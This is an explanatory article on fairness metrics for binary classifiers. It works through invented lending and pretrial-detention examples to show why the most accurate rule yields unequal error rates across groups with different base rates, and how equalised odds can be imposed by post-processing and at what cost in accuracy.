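# Why equal error rates and accuracy conflict in binary classifiers, and what the choice of threshold changes

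## Accuracy, error rates, base rates and thresholds

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts people into two classes, such as those who will probably repay a loan and those who won't. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use such rules, and every rule makes mistakes. One common aim is accuracy, which means making as few mistakes as possible overall. Another, called separation or equalised odds, is to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group, for instance among men and women. These aims often conflict when the outcome is more common in one group than in another. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces such arguments to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, long before the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending.

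### The confusion table

In an invented example, a lender has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. In group A 500 people would repay, and in group B 300 would. Repayment is the "positive" outcome and default the "negative" one. The lender doesn't know who would repay, so it relies on a classifier that labels each applicant positive (lend) or negative (refuse). Each applicant falls into one of four cells, depending on their label and whether they would repay, and the counts in these cells make up the confusion table.

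| True outcome and label | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, gets the loan (true positive) | 400 | 210 |
| Would repay, gets a refusal (false negative) | 100 | 90 |
| Would default, gets the loan (false positive) | 100 | 70 |
| Would default, gets a refusal (true negative) | 400 | 630 |

The "positive" class can be a good or a bad outcome. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) call a failure on parole a positive because the assessment is meant to detect failure. Their false positive is a harmless person marked as dangerous, whereas the lender's is a defaulter who gets a loan. Even within lending, many analysts of loan default make default the positive class, which swaps the meanings of false positives and false negatives, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) warn in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness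 and machine learning.

The base rate, p, is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive. It is 0.50 in group A and 0.30 in group B. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive. At this lender, 400 of 500 good borrowers in group A get a loan (TPR 0.80), as do 210 of 300 in group B (TPR 0.70). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that the classifier labels positive. Here, 100 of 500 defaulters in group A get a loan (FPR 0.20), as do 70 of 700 in group B (FPR 0.10). The false negative rate (FNR) is 1 minus TPR, and the true negative rate (TNR) is 1 minus FPR.

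TPR and FPR divide by the number of people with a given true outcome, not by the size of the group or the number of loans. Two groups with different base rates can therefore have the same TPR and FPR.

The error-rate gap between the groups consists of two numbers, one for TPR and one for FPR. At this lender both happen to be 0.10. Software often merges them into one figure, which can hide the kind of error that differs between groups. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online textbook page, describes a classifier trained on synthetic hiring data. Its FNR is 0.19 for men and 0.36 for non-binary applicants, so the TPR gap is 0.17, while the widest FPR gap is 0.03. The standard summary reports only the larger gap, so it doesn't show that the groups differ almost entirely in how often the model rejects suitable candidates.

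### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all people whom the classifier gets right. In group A it is (400 + 400)/1,000 = 0.80, and in group B (210 + 630)/1,000 = 0.84. The same number comes out of the two rates and the base rate:

accuracy = p·TPR + (1 − p)·TNR

For group B this is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.84. Accuracy within a group is an average of its true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), weighted by the group's shares of positives and negatives. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) hold TPR at 0.80 and TNR at 0.90 and vary only the share of positives. As that share falls from 0.5 to 0.001, accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.90.

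Balanced accuracy fixes the weights at one half each:

balanced accuracy = ½·TPR + ½·TNR

Balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.80)/2 = 0.80 for group A and (0.70 + 0.90)/2 = 0.80 for group B. (A few fairness studies use the term for other averages.) Group B's four-point lead in accuracy therefore comes entirely from how accuracy weights the two rates: group B has more defaulters, and the classifier is good at spotting defaulters. Neither accuracy nor balanced accuracy shows that the classifier is right about only 70% of good borrowers in group B, compared with 80% in group A.

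Accuracy and balanced accuracy differ most when positives are rare. In another of their constructed cases, Baygin and colleagues take 10,000 people, of whom 100 are positive. A rule that labels everybody negative has an accuracy of 0.99 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives, with 495 false alarms, has a lower accuracy (0.949) but a much higher balanced accuracy (0.875).

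The choice between accuracy and balanced accuracy depends on how much each kind of error matters, which the confusion table does not show. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two classifiers that detect policy violations in the output of language models, using a sample of 1,000 with 83 real violations. The first catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms; the second catches 47 and raises 69. The first therefore finds 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, and the second classifier scores higher, 0.90 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy counts one missed violation as much as about eleven false alarms, because there are about eleven times as many harmless items as violations, and the first classifier scores higher, 0.81 to 0.75. Collot and colleagues want this weighting because they need to compare violation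 rates between models, and for that purpose the difference between TPR and FPR is what matters. A lender who loses the same amount from each kind of mistake has no such reason to use balanced accuracy.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most classifiers first compute a score, usually an estimate of how likely the positive outcome is. Someone then picks a threshold, and people who score at or above it get the positive label. A score is group-aware if it uses the person's group as an input, and group-blind otherwise. The invented lender's score takes four values.

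| Score | Group A: applicants (of whom would repay) | Group B: applicants (of whom would repay) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 250 (225) | 70 (63) |
| 0.7 | 250 (175) | 210 (147) |
| 0.3 | 250 (75) | 90 (27) |
| 0.1 | 250 (25) | 630 (63) |

With the threshold at 0.5, applicants who score 0.7 or 0.9 get a loan, and the counts add up to the confusion table above.

This score is calibrated within each group, meaning that its value equals the fraction of people with that score who repay. Of the applicants who score 0.7, 70% repay in both group A (175 of 250) and group B (147 of 210). A lender can therefore interpret a calibrated score the same way for applicants from either group. Models are often calibrated by group without special effort. In *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained an ordinary model to predict income from US census data for three states. Its scores were close to calibrated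 for each of the three largest racial groups, although they had not required this. Such calibration generally depends on the model being able to detect a person's group, directly or through other features.

Calibration is different from ranking people well. Baygin and colleagues stretched and shrank one set of 5,000 predicted probabilities without changing their order. All three versions had an accuracy of 0.769 at a threshold of 0.5, but only the original was calibrated. Calibration also does not make error rates equal. The lender's score is calibrated in both groups, but 45% of good borrowers in group A reach the top score, compared with 21% in group B.

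Moving the threshold reduces one type of error and increases the other. In group A, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the number of defaulters who get loans from 100 to 25, but raises the number of good borrowers who are refused from 100 to 275. If the threshold is lowered to 0.2 instead, 275 defaulters get loans and 25 good borrowers are refused.

| Threshold | Group A: FPR, TPR | Group B: FPR, TPR |
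|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.01, 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.55, 0.95 | 0.19, 0.79 |

Plotting these pairs, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical, gives the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. It runs from the lower left corner, where nobody gets a loan, to the upper right, where everybody does. A lottery would fall on the diagonal between these corners, because it approves good borrowers and defaulters at the same rate. The height of a point above the diagonal is TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so the point highest above the diagonal also has the best balanced accuracy. Changing the threshold moves the classifier along its curve. Raising the curve requires a better score, which usually means better data. Each group has its own curve, and a shared threshold generally corresponds to a different point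 on each.

### Separation and its neighbours

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalised odds as a conditional independence. Write Y for the true outcome, Ŷ for the classifier's label and G for the group. The classifier satisfies the criterion if Ŷ is independent of G given Y. In words: for someone who already knows whether an applicant would repay, learning the applicant's group gives no further help in guessing the label. With two outcomes and two groups this comes to two equalities:

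P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B), so that TPR is equal

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B), so that FPR is equal

The invented lender meets neither condition, but an example from Berk and colleagues meets both. They made up parole records for 1,000 women, half of whom fail on parole, and 1,500 men, two thirds of whom fail. In both groups, their rule misclassifies 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed, so separation holds exactly even though the base rates differ. But when the rule predicts success, it is wrong for 40% of the women and 57% of the men.

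Some criteria require only half of separation. Equal opportunity, also from Hardt and colleagues, requires equal TPR but not equal FPR. Good borrowers should have the same chance of a loan in every group, but defaulters' chances may differ. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, study predictive equality, which requires only equal FPR. In their setting, pretrial detention, it means that among defendants who would not commit a violent crime if released, courts detain the same share in each racial group. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) lists both conditions as relaxations of separation. Equal accuracy across groups is a different criterion because, as *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) points out, it does not distinguish between kinds of error. Two groups could each have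 an accuracy of 0.80 even if every mistake in one is a refusal to a good borrower and every mistake in the other is a loan to a defaulter.

Equal selection rates, often called demographic parity or statistical parity, require that the same share of each group gets the positive label, regardless of true outcomes. The invented lender approves 500 people in group A and 280 in group B, so it fails this criterion too. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, note that many legal and professional frameworks adopt equal selection rates because an auditor can check them without knowing who was truly positive. Checking separation requires that information, which a real lender rarely has for the people it turned away.

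When base rates differ, a perfect classifier satisfies separation but not demographic parity. It approves every good borrower and no defaulter, so TPR is 1 and FPR is 0 in each group, whatever the base rates are. Its selection rates equal the base rates, 0.50 and 0.30. To equalise them, the lender would have to refuse 200 good borrowers in group A, lend to 200 defaulters in group B, or do some of each. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious objection to demographic parity, since a classifier that predicts every outcome correctly can hardly be discriminating. Their argument depends on the recorded outcomes, which may themselves reflect earlier unfair treatment.

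A useless classifier can also easily satisfy separation. In a mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues, a bank preselects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, both in a group with a base rate of one third and in a group with a base rate of 0.1. The TPR, FPR and selection rate are all 30% in both groups, but the selection is no better than random. The difficulty arises between these extremes, with classifiers that are informative but imperfect, as practically all real ones are.

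The argument for equalising error rates is that each mistake harms someone, and the higher error rates may fall on groups that are already badly off. *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the standard reply that the best available predictor generally has unequal error rates when base rates differ, so forcing them to be equal makes it perform worse for some groups than it could. Why does the most accurate classifier have unequal error rates when base rates differ, and how much accuracy does a decision-maker lose by equalising them? How does the gap in error rates change when the threshold is chosen to maximise balanced accuracy instead of accuracy?

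## Why the most accurate rule makes unequal errors

A lender that knows the probability r that an applicant will repay is right with probability r if it lends and 1 − r if it refuses. It is therefore most likely to be right if it lends when r is at least 0.5 and refuses otherwise. Accuracy is an average over people, so the lender can decide each case separately, and no other rule based on the same information makes fewer mistakes on average. The invented lender followed this rule when it set its threshold at 0.5, but its TPR and FPR still differed between the groups because r depends on the base rate.

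### How the base rate raises the bar

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For a member of a group with base rate p:

odds of a positive outcome given the evidence = p/(1 − p) × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among positives than among negatives. A probability of at least 0.5 means odds of at least 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − p)/p, where p is the base rate. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, the ratio must be at least 1, so any evidence that favours repayment is enough. In a group with a base rate of 0.2, it must be at least 4, so a person needs evidence four times as strong to get the same label.

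The running example has two groups of equal size. Half the people in group A are positive, and a fifth of those in group B are. The decision-maker knows each person's group and sees one number about them, the signal x. In both groups, the signal for negatives follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the signal for positives follows N(2,1). Positives in B are therefore as likely to have a high signal as positives in A, and the groups differ only in their base rates.

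The likelihood ratio at x is the ratio of the two normal densities, which simplifies to exp(2x − 2). Setting it equal to (1 − p)/p gives the most accurate cut, meaning the value of the signal at which the label changes from negative to positive:

x = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p)

| | Group A | Group B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Cut on the signal | 1.00 | 1.69 | – |
| TPR | 0.841 | 0.621 | – |
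| FPR | 0.159 | 0.045 | – |
| Accuracy | 0.841 | 0.888 | 0.865 |

The figures for the running example are original calculations from the normal distribution, not published results. Group B's true positive rate (TPR) is 0.22 lower than group A's, so it has more misses, and its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.11 lower, so it has fewer false alarms. If a positive label means a loan, good borrowers in group B are wrongly refused more often than those in group A, but if it means detention before trial, harmless defendants in group A are wrongly detained more often than those in group B.

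A person in group A with a signal of 1.3 has a 65% chance of being positive, while a person in group B with the same signal has a 31% chance. The most accurate rule therefore labels the first positive and the second negative. It uses the same probability cutoff for both groups, so its signal cutoff differs between them. Much of the dispute about error rates is over whether the probability cutoff or the signal cutoff should be the same for both groups.

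### Ignoring the group

A decision-maker who ignores the group has to use one cut for everybody. In the running example, any single cut satisfies separation. The signal has the same distribution among positives in both groups, so the same share of each group's positives falls above the cut. The same is true of negatives.

The single cut with the highest overall accuracy is 1.31, based on the pooled base rate of 0.35. It gives both groups a TPR of 0.755 and an FPR of 0.095. Accuracy is 0.830 in A, 0.875 in B and 0.852 overall. This cut makes about 12 more mistakes per 1,000 people than the most accurate rule.

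Those extra mistakes occur in both groups. With the higher cutoff in group A, the lender turns away 43 more good borrowers per 1,000 applicants, but only 32 more defaulters. With the lower cutoff in group B, it accepts 27 more good borrowers per 1,000 applicants, but also 40 more defaulters. The lender now refuses some people in A who are likely to repay and lends to some people in B who are likely to default.

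Ignoring the group equalises error rates here only because, among people with the same outcome, the signal has the same distribution in both groups, which is seldom true of real features. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, estimated diabetes risk for about 15,000 US adults. Asian patients had diabetes more often than white patients of the same age and body mass index. A model without race therefore underestimated Asian patients' risk, and a nominal screening threshold of 1.5% was in effect about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Leaving out the group may also have very little effect, because other features can reveal it. Hardt and colleagues call such features "redundant encodings".

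### The same result on the ROC curve

The ROC curve gives the same cuts and makes it easier to see when accuracy and separation can agree. Accuracy within a group weights TPR by p and TNR by 1 − p, so a rise in FPR leaves accuracy unchanged only if TPR rises by (1 − p)/p times as much. Points of equal accuracy therefore lie on straight lines with slope (1 − p)/p, and lines nearer the upper left corner have higher accuracy. The most accurate point on the curve is where it touches the highest of these lines that it reaches.

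Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the general version, in which the two kinds of error may have different costs:

slope = (cost of a false positive × share of negatives) / (cost of a false negative × share of positives)

In their example, negatives outnumber positives by five to one. If both errors are equally bad, the slope is 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be in fraud detection, the slope falls to 1/5. The best point then moves far up and to the right, where the classifier raises many more alarms.

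With equal costs, the slopes in the running example are 1 for group A and 4 for group B, the same numbers that Bayes' rule gave. Lowering the cut slightly raises TPR in proportion to the density of positives at the cut and FPR in proportion to the density of negatives, so the slope of the curve at any point is the likelihood ratio at that cut. Both groups share one curve here, but the steeper line for group B touches it where TPR and FPR are both smaller.

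The curve also shows that the highest accuracy possible under separation in this example is 0.852, even if the rule uses group membership. Separation requires both groups to have the same TPR and FPR, so they share a single point, with pooled accuracy 0.35·TPR + 0.65·(1 − FPR). No rule based on this signal can reach a point above the curve. Accuracy along the curve is highest where the slope is 0.65/0.35, at the single cut of 1.31.

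### When accuracy and separation agree

For the most accurate rule to satisfy separation, both groups' best points must coincide. On smooth curves, this means both curves pass through the same point, and each has slope (1 − p)/p there, where p is that group's base rate. If the groups share a smooth, strictly concave curve, meaning one that flattens steadily from left to right, each point has one slope and each slope occurs at only one point, so the best points coincide only if the base rates are equal.

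When the curve has a corner instead of being smooth, groups with different base rates can share the same most accurate point. *The VOROS* (2024) explains that a point on the outer edge of the curve is optimal if a line of the required slope can rest against the curve there, and lines of many different slopes can rest on a corner. Suppose the only evidence is a test with two possible results, which comes out positive for 80% of positives and 10% of negatives in both groups. Its curve has a single corner, at FPR 0.10 and TPR 0.80. The slope is 8 to the left of the corner and 0.22 to the right, so the corner is the most accurate point for every base rate from 0.11 to 0.82. For groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the most accurate rule is to follow the test result, because no one has intermediate evidence that would make the decision depend on the group's base rate. Both groups then have the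 same error rates, so separation would not reduce accuracy.

If the groups have different smooth curves, their error rates can agree only by coincidence, when the curves meet at a point where each has the slope its group's base rate requires. Some families of curves rule this out. For example, if the signal is normal with standard deviation 1 for positives and negatives in every group, and only the distance between their means varies by group, then one pair of FPR and TPR values strictly between 0 and 1 determines the whole curve. Two such curves that meet at an informative point are therefore the same curve, so agreement there again requires equal base rates.

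Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues proved that this coincidence is rare. Their theorem covers any optimal threshold strictly between 0 and 1, and assumes that the probabilities r in each group are spread out smoothly rather than concentrated at single values. For almost every combination of such distributions, the best rule violates equal FPR, and therefore separation. Here "almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a combination picked at random has zero probability of being one. The proof uses the fact that even a tiny change in one group's distribution breaks an exact equality, so the theorem doesn't show how large the gap is, and it could be trivially small.

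Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) give a minimum size in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, though for scores instead of labels. They measure how far the average score of people with the same outcome differs from group to group. For the best possible score, the average difference is at least the noise multiplied by the spread in base rates. The noise is the share of the variation in outcomes that the features and the group leave unexplained. The spread is the average distance between each group's base rate and the pooled one. In the running example, the noise is about 0.43 and the spread is 0.15, so the difference is at least 0.06. If prediction is perfect, the noise and the minimum are both zero.

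More training data therefore does not remove the separation gap. It brings a learned score closer to the best possible score, which also has the gap. Liu and colleagues tested this on census records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. As they added training examples, the model's predictions improved, but the gap did not shrink.

### One threshold for everybody

Maximum accuracy is the right aim only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved a result in 2017 that covers other costs too, using pretrial detention as their case. Let r be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released. Let d be the probability that the rule detains this defendant, and c the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. The utility of the rule is the average over all defendants of

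d × (r − c)

Detaining someone raises this average when r is above c and lowers it when r is below c. The best rule therefore detains everyone with r of at least c, whatever their group. Setting c = 0.5 gives the most accurate rule. Weighing the two kinds of error differently moves the threshold by the same amount for everyone. In the diabetes example, if early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a blood test, the right threshold is a 2% risk for every patient.

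The theorem also describes the best rule with equal FPR, which uses a threshold within each group, but generally a different one for each. The proof considers a rule that has equal FPR but, within some group, detains lower-risk defendants while releasing higher-risk ones. Lower-risk defendants are more often harmless, so the court can release some of them and detain a larger number of higher-risk defendants without changing the group's FPR. It then detains more people but the same number of harmless ones, so it prevents more crimes. Any rule that doesn't use a threshold within each group can be improved this way, so the best rule must use thresholds.

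Error rates can differ between groups even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at very high risk. With a single threshold, this population had a higher detention rate and a higher FPR. The running example shows a similar effect if both groups have a base rate of 0.5 but the positives in group B have a mean signal of 1 instead of 2. The most accurate cut for B is then 0.5, which gives a TPR of 0.691 and an FPR of 0.309, compared with 0.841 and 0.159 in A. B has more errors of both kinds because its signal is less informative.

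The uniform threshold is optimal only under certain assumptions. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier paper also titled *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, list several situations where it may not be optimal. Detention may do more social harm in one group than in another, a lender may have too little capital to fund every qualified borrower, or the value of one decision may depend on others, as when a college wants a diverse class.

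### Identical statistics, different causes

Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios to show that error rates reveal little about the source of a gap. In one, a decision-maker sees two features. The first, such as a driving record, depends on the group only through the true outcome. The second, such as the language spoken at home, indicates the group and carries no other information about the outcome. The most accurate score adds the two features together, so people in the group with the lower base rate get a lower score for the same driving record, which looks like profiling. A score based on the driving record alone would satisfy separation.

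In the other scenario, the decision-maker sees a feature such as income, which differs between the groups and directly determines the chance of repayment. Once income is known, knowing the group doesn't improve the prediction. The most accurate score therefore uses income alone, which few people would call profiling, but it violates separation. To satisfy separation, the decision-maker has to look up each person's group and adjust the score, which Hardt and colleagues describe as a form of "corrective discrimination".

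The two scenarios use numbers that make the joint distribution of outcome, group, the most accurate score and the score that satisfies separation identical in both, so no test based on these quantities can tell the scenarios apart. Even access to the features is little help to an auditor who does not know what they mean or what causes what.

The running example has the same structure as their driving-record scenario, but its base rates are less extreme than theirs (0.88 and 0.12). It can also be rewritten as the income scenario. Suppose the lender sees only a number z, equal to x for people in group A and x − 0.69 for people in group B. The chance of repayment then depends on z alone. The most accurate rule is a cut of z = 1 for everybody, so the lender doesn't need to know anyone's group. Each group's TPR and FPR are the same as before. To satisfy separation, the lender would need to know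 the group and use cuts of 1.31 for A and 0.62 for B. A lender that penalises people for their group can therefore have the same error rates as one that doesn't know their group.

### The infra-marginality objection

This ambiguity is the basis of the main objection to equalising error rates. Economists distinguish the marginal case, a person right at the threshold, from infra-marginal cases, people well beyond it. A court that detains members of one group at a 25% risk and members of another only at 35% treats marginal cases differently, and most people would call that discrimination. But TPR and FPR do not measure where the threshold lies. They count everybody beyond it, so they also depend on how risk is spread within the group. For accurate probabilities, this is visible in the formula:

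FPR = (sum of 1 − r over people labelled positive) / (sum of 1 − r over the whole group)

A group can have a high FPR because its threshold is low or because many of its members have a high r. The error rates alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

Equalising FPR in diabetes screening seems to help nobody. With a risk threshold of 1.5% for all patients, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues found an FPR of 79% among Asian Americans, whose incidence of diabetes was 11%, and 67% among white Americans, whose incidence was 9%. A health service could close the gap by using a different threshold for each group, but it would then fail to test some Asian patients whose risk justifies a test, or test some white patients whose risk does not. The number of tests is not limited, so making one patient worse off would not help another.

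FPR can also fall without anyone being treated better. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start to pursue minor drug offences, mostly in Black communities. The new defendants pose little risk of violence, so the courts release them before trial. As an invented example, suppose courts used to detain 100 of 500 harmless Black defendants, an FPR of 20%. If prosecutors bring in another 500 harmless people and the courts release them all, the FPR falls to 10%, but the same 100 people are still in jail and 500 more have been arrested.

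The objection is strong when r is accurate and the decision mainly affects the person concerned, as in the diabetes case. It is weaker when the data are wrong. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, a model trained on arrests overstates the risk of Black defendants, so a uniform threshold on predicted risk corresponds to different levels of true risk for the two groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem but doubt that equalising error rates would fix it.

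A uniform threshold can also conceal deliberate discrimination. In another of their examples, a bank scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. Black and white applicants within a neighbourhood default at similar rates, so the scores are calibrated, and the bank applies one threshold to everyone. Yet it refuses nearly all Black applicants, including many whom a full credit check would have approved. The bank looks fair by the marginal standard, but comparing TPRs would show that creditworthy Black applicants hardly ever get a loan. An error-rate gap is therefore a good reason to investigate a classifier but poor evidence of what is wrong with it. Hardt and colleagues largely agree. They present their criterion as a way to find possible problems and say that violating it does not prove unfairness.

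### Who should bear the uncertainty

Their reply to the objection concerns who bears the consequences of imperfect prediction. In the running example, the most accurate rule refuses 38% of good borrowers in group B and 16% in group A. The good borrowers in B have done nothing to deserve this, since their signals are as strong as those of good borrowers in A, and a lender with perfect information would approve them all. The lender refuses them more often because it can't reliably tell them apart from defaulters, who are more common in B than in A. Hardt and colleagues write that separation transfers the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision-maker. The lender accepts lower accuracy but, unlike the applicants, can improve the predictions by collecting better data.

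A better signal reduces the accuracy lost to separation. If the mean signal of positives is 3 instead of 2, the best accuracy under separation rises from 0.852 to 0.937, and the loss compared with the most accurate rule falls from 1.2 percentage points to about 0.5. But a lender not bound by separation would also want the better signal, because its accuracy would rise from 0.865 to 0.942. Separation adds only a modest incentive to improve the signal, since the improvement raises accuracy by 8.5 points under separation and 7.7 without it. The incentive is much stronger when one group has a lower ROC curve than the other, because under separation the lower curve limits the accuracy of decisions about everyone. The lender then has a reason to improve its data on that group even if the group is small.

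Corbett-Davies and Goel respond that a high FPR is not a sign of poor information. In the Florida data they use, the score ranked Black defendants about as well as white defendants, although the FPR for Black defendants was much higher. A designer could lower that FPR by making the predictions worse. To show this, they merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger classes and gave everyone in a class its average risk. Fewer people were then scored as high-risk, and FPR became equal across races when the score for Black defendants was barely better than random. This is a serious problem for a requirement of equal FPR alone. Separation is harder to satisfy in this way because it also requires equal TPR, and a nearly random score has a TPR close to its FPR. The designer would have to make decisions about white defendants nearly random as well, which would greatly reduce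 accuracy.

Neither argument settles whether good borrowers in group B have a claim to the same chance of a loan as good borrowers in group A, or only to the same treatment as other people with the same r. Survey evidence suggests that people's views depend on what they know about the groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer-detection systems. Participants preferred systems with equal accuracy for both racial groups when they didn't know how accurate separate models were for each group, or learned that those models were equally accurate. When they learned that separate models reached, for instance, 88% for one group and 78% for the other, they tended to rate a system that kept this difference as fairer. The amount of training data for each group also affected their ratings. The survey asked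 about accuracy, not TPR and FPR. Participants were recruited through university mailing lists and data-science groups on LinkedIn, so patients or loan applicants might answer differently.

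## How equalised odds is imposed and what it costs

A decision-maker can equalise error rates without training a new classifier. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this by changing some of the existing classifier's decisions afterwards, a technique known as post-processing. Their method does not use people's features. Setting it up requires past data on the classifier's labels or scores, people's groups and their true outcomes. Applying it to a new person requires only that person's label or score and group.

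### Correcting a yes-or-no label

Suppose the invented lender buys its classifier from a supplier that reveals only the label. The lender can follow or override each label, but it knows nothing else about an applicant except their group, so it has to pick at random which labels to override.

In group A, following every label gives an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.80, or the point (0.20, 0.80). Refusing everybody gives (0, 0), lending to everybody gives (1, 1), and doing the opposite of every label gives (0.80, 0.20). The lender can reach any point inside the four-sided figure with these corners, but none outside it, by choosing randomly among the four policies. Group B's figure has corners at (0, 0), (0.10, 0.70), (1, 1) and (0.90, 0.30). Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same FPR and TPR, so the lender has to choose a point where the two figures overlap.

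Finding the best point in the overlap is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. The unknowns are four probabilities. Let a₁ and a₀ be the chance of a loan in group A after a positive and a negative label, and b₁ and b₀ the same for group B. The lender maximises accuracy, which is 0.4·TPR + 0.6·(1 − FPR) because the pooled base rate is 0.4, subject to two equalities:

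TPR: 0.80a₁ + 0.20a₀ = 0.70b₁ + 0.30b₀

FPR: 0.20a₁ + 0.80a₀ = 0.10b₁ + 0.90b₀

The solution is a₁ = 10/11, a₀ = 0, b₁ = 1 and b₀ = 1/11. The lender therefore turns down one in eleven of the group A applicants the classifier approved, and lends to one in eleven of the group B applicants it rejected. Both groups then have a TPR of 0.727 and an FPR of 0.182, and accuracy falls from 0.82 to 0.782.

Overriding labels causes many errors, because the lender does not know which labels are wrong when it overrides them. The lender refuses about 45 people in group A, of whom 36 would have repaid, and lends to about 65 in group B, of whom 57 will default.

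### Using the score

With the score, the lender can choose which applicants' decisions to override. If the two groups' ROC curves cross at a point with an acceptable balance of errors, a fixed threshold for each group is enough to give both groups the same error rates. Often the curves don't cross, or they cross where the balance is poor.

Hardt and colleagues therefore allow a lottery between two thresholds. People above the upper threshold always get the loan, people below the lower one never do, and people in between get it with a fixed probability. The lender can reach any point on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on the curve by varying that probability. If the lender also varies the thresholds, it can reach any point between the diagonal and the curve's convex hull, which is the curve with straight lines bridging any dents.

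For the invented lender, the best rule of this kind has a TPR of 0.792 and an FPR of 0.196 in both groups. In group A it lends to everyone who scores 0.9 and to all but one in 42 of those who score 0.7. In group B it lends to everyone who scores 0.3 or more, and to one in 126 of those who score 0.1. Accuracy is 0.799, a loss of 2.1 points instead of 3.8. The lottery now changes the outcome for about 11 applicants out of 2,000, compared with 111 when the lender had only the label.

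Separation requires both groups to have the same FPR and TPR, so the lender can only use points that both groups can reach. At each FPR, the highest TPR available is therefore the one on the lower of the two groups' ROC curves, or on the lowest curve if there are more groups. The group with the higher curve has to come down to this level because the lender can't raise the lower curve without more information. The lender can bring it down by adding a lottery to its decisions for that group.

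Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy than equalised odds, because only the true positive rates have to match and each group can stay on its own ROC curve. If the curves are continuous, one fixed threshold per group is enough, and the lender doesn't need to randomise any decisions.

### How good the corrected classifier is

Post-processing ignores the features, but Hardt and colleagues proved that no classifier satisfying separation can do better if the score is the true probability r, computed from the features and the group. Given any classifier that satisfies separation, we can replace each person's features with those of a randomly chosen person with the same r and the same group, then run the classifier on those. Both people have the same chance of a positive outcome, so the swap leaves every error rate unchanged. The new rule depends only on r and the group, so post-processing could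 have produced it.

Real scores only approximate r. The near-optimality theorem limits the damage. Let d be the largest difference between the share of people above a threshold under the learned score and under r, over all thresholds, both groups and both outcomes. For a loss that never exceeds 1, such as the error rate:

expected loss of the corrected classifier ≤ lowest expected loss possible under separation + 2√2·d

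If d is 0.01, the corrected classifier makes at most 2.8 more mistakes per 100 people than the best classifier that satisfies separation. This guarantee is loose, because imposing separation often adds fewer mistakes than that in total. It also compares the classifier only with others that satisfy separation, so it doesn't limit the accuracy lost by imposing separation. When the learned score is far from r, the guarantee is weak. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) cites a 2017 analysis by Woodworth and colleagues in which post-processing falls short of the best accuracy possible under equalised odds.

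### What full and partial equality cost

In the running example, both groups share one ROC curve, so equalised odds can be achieved without randomising decisions. The method gives both groups the same threshold of 1.31, and accuracy falls by 1.2 points.

| Rule | Cuts (A, B) | Group A: TPR, FPR | Group B: TPR, FPR | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1.00, 1.69 | 0.841, 0.159 | 0.621, 0.045 | 0.865 |
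| Halfway | 1.15, 1.50 | 0.801, 0.124 | 0.691, 0.067 | 0.862 |
| Equalised | 1.31, 1.31 | 0.755, 0.095 | 0.755, 0.095 | 0.852 |

Moving each threshold halfway to 1.31 reduces the TPR gap from 0.22 to 0.11 and the FPR gap from 0.11 to 0.06. This lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, a quarter of the loss from full equalisation.

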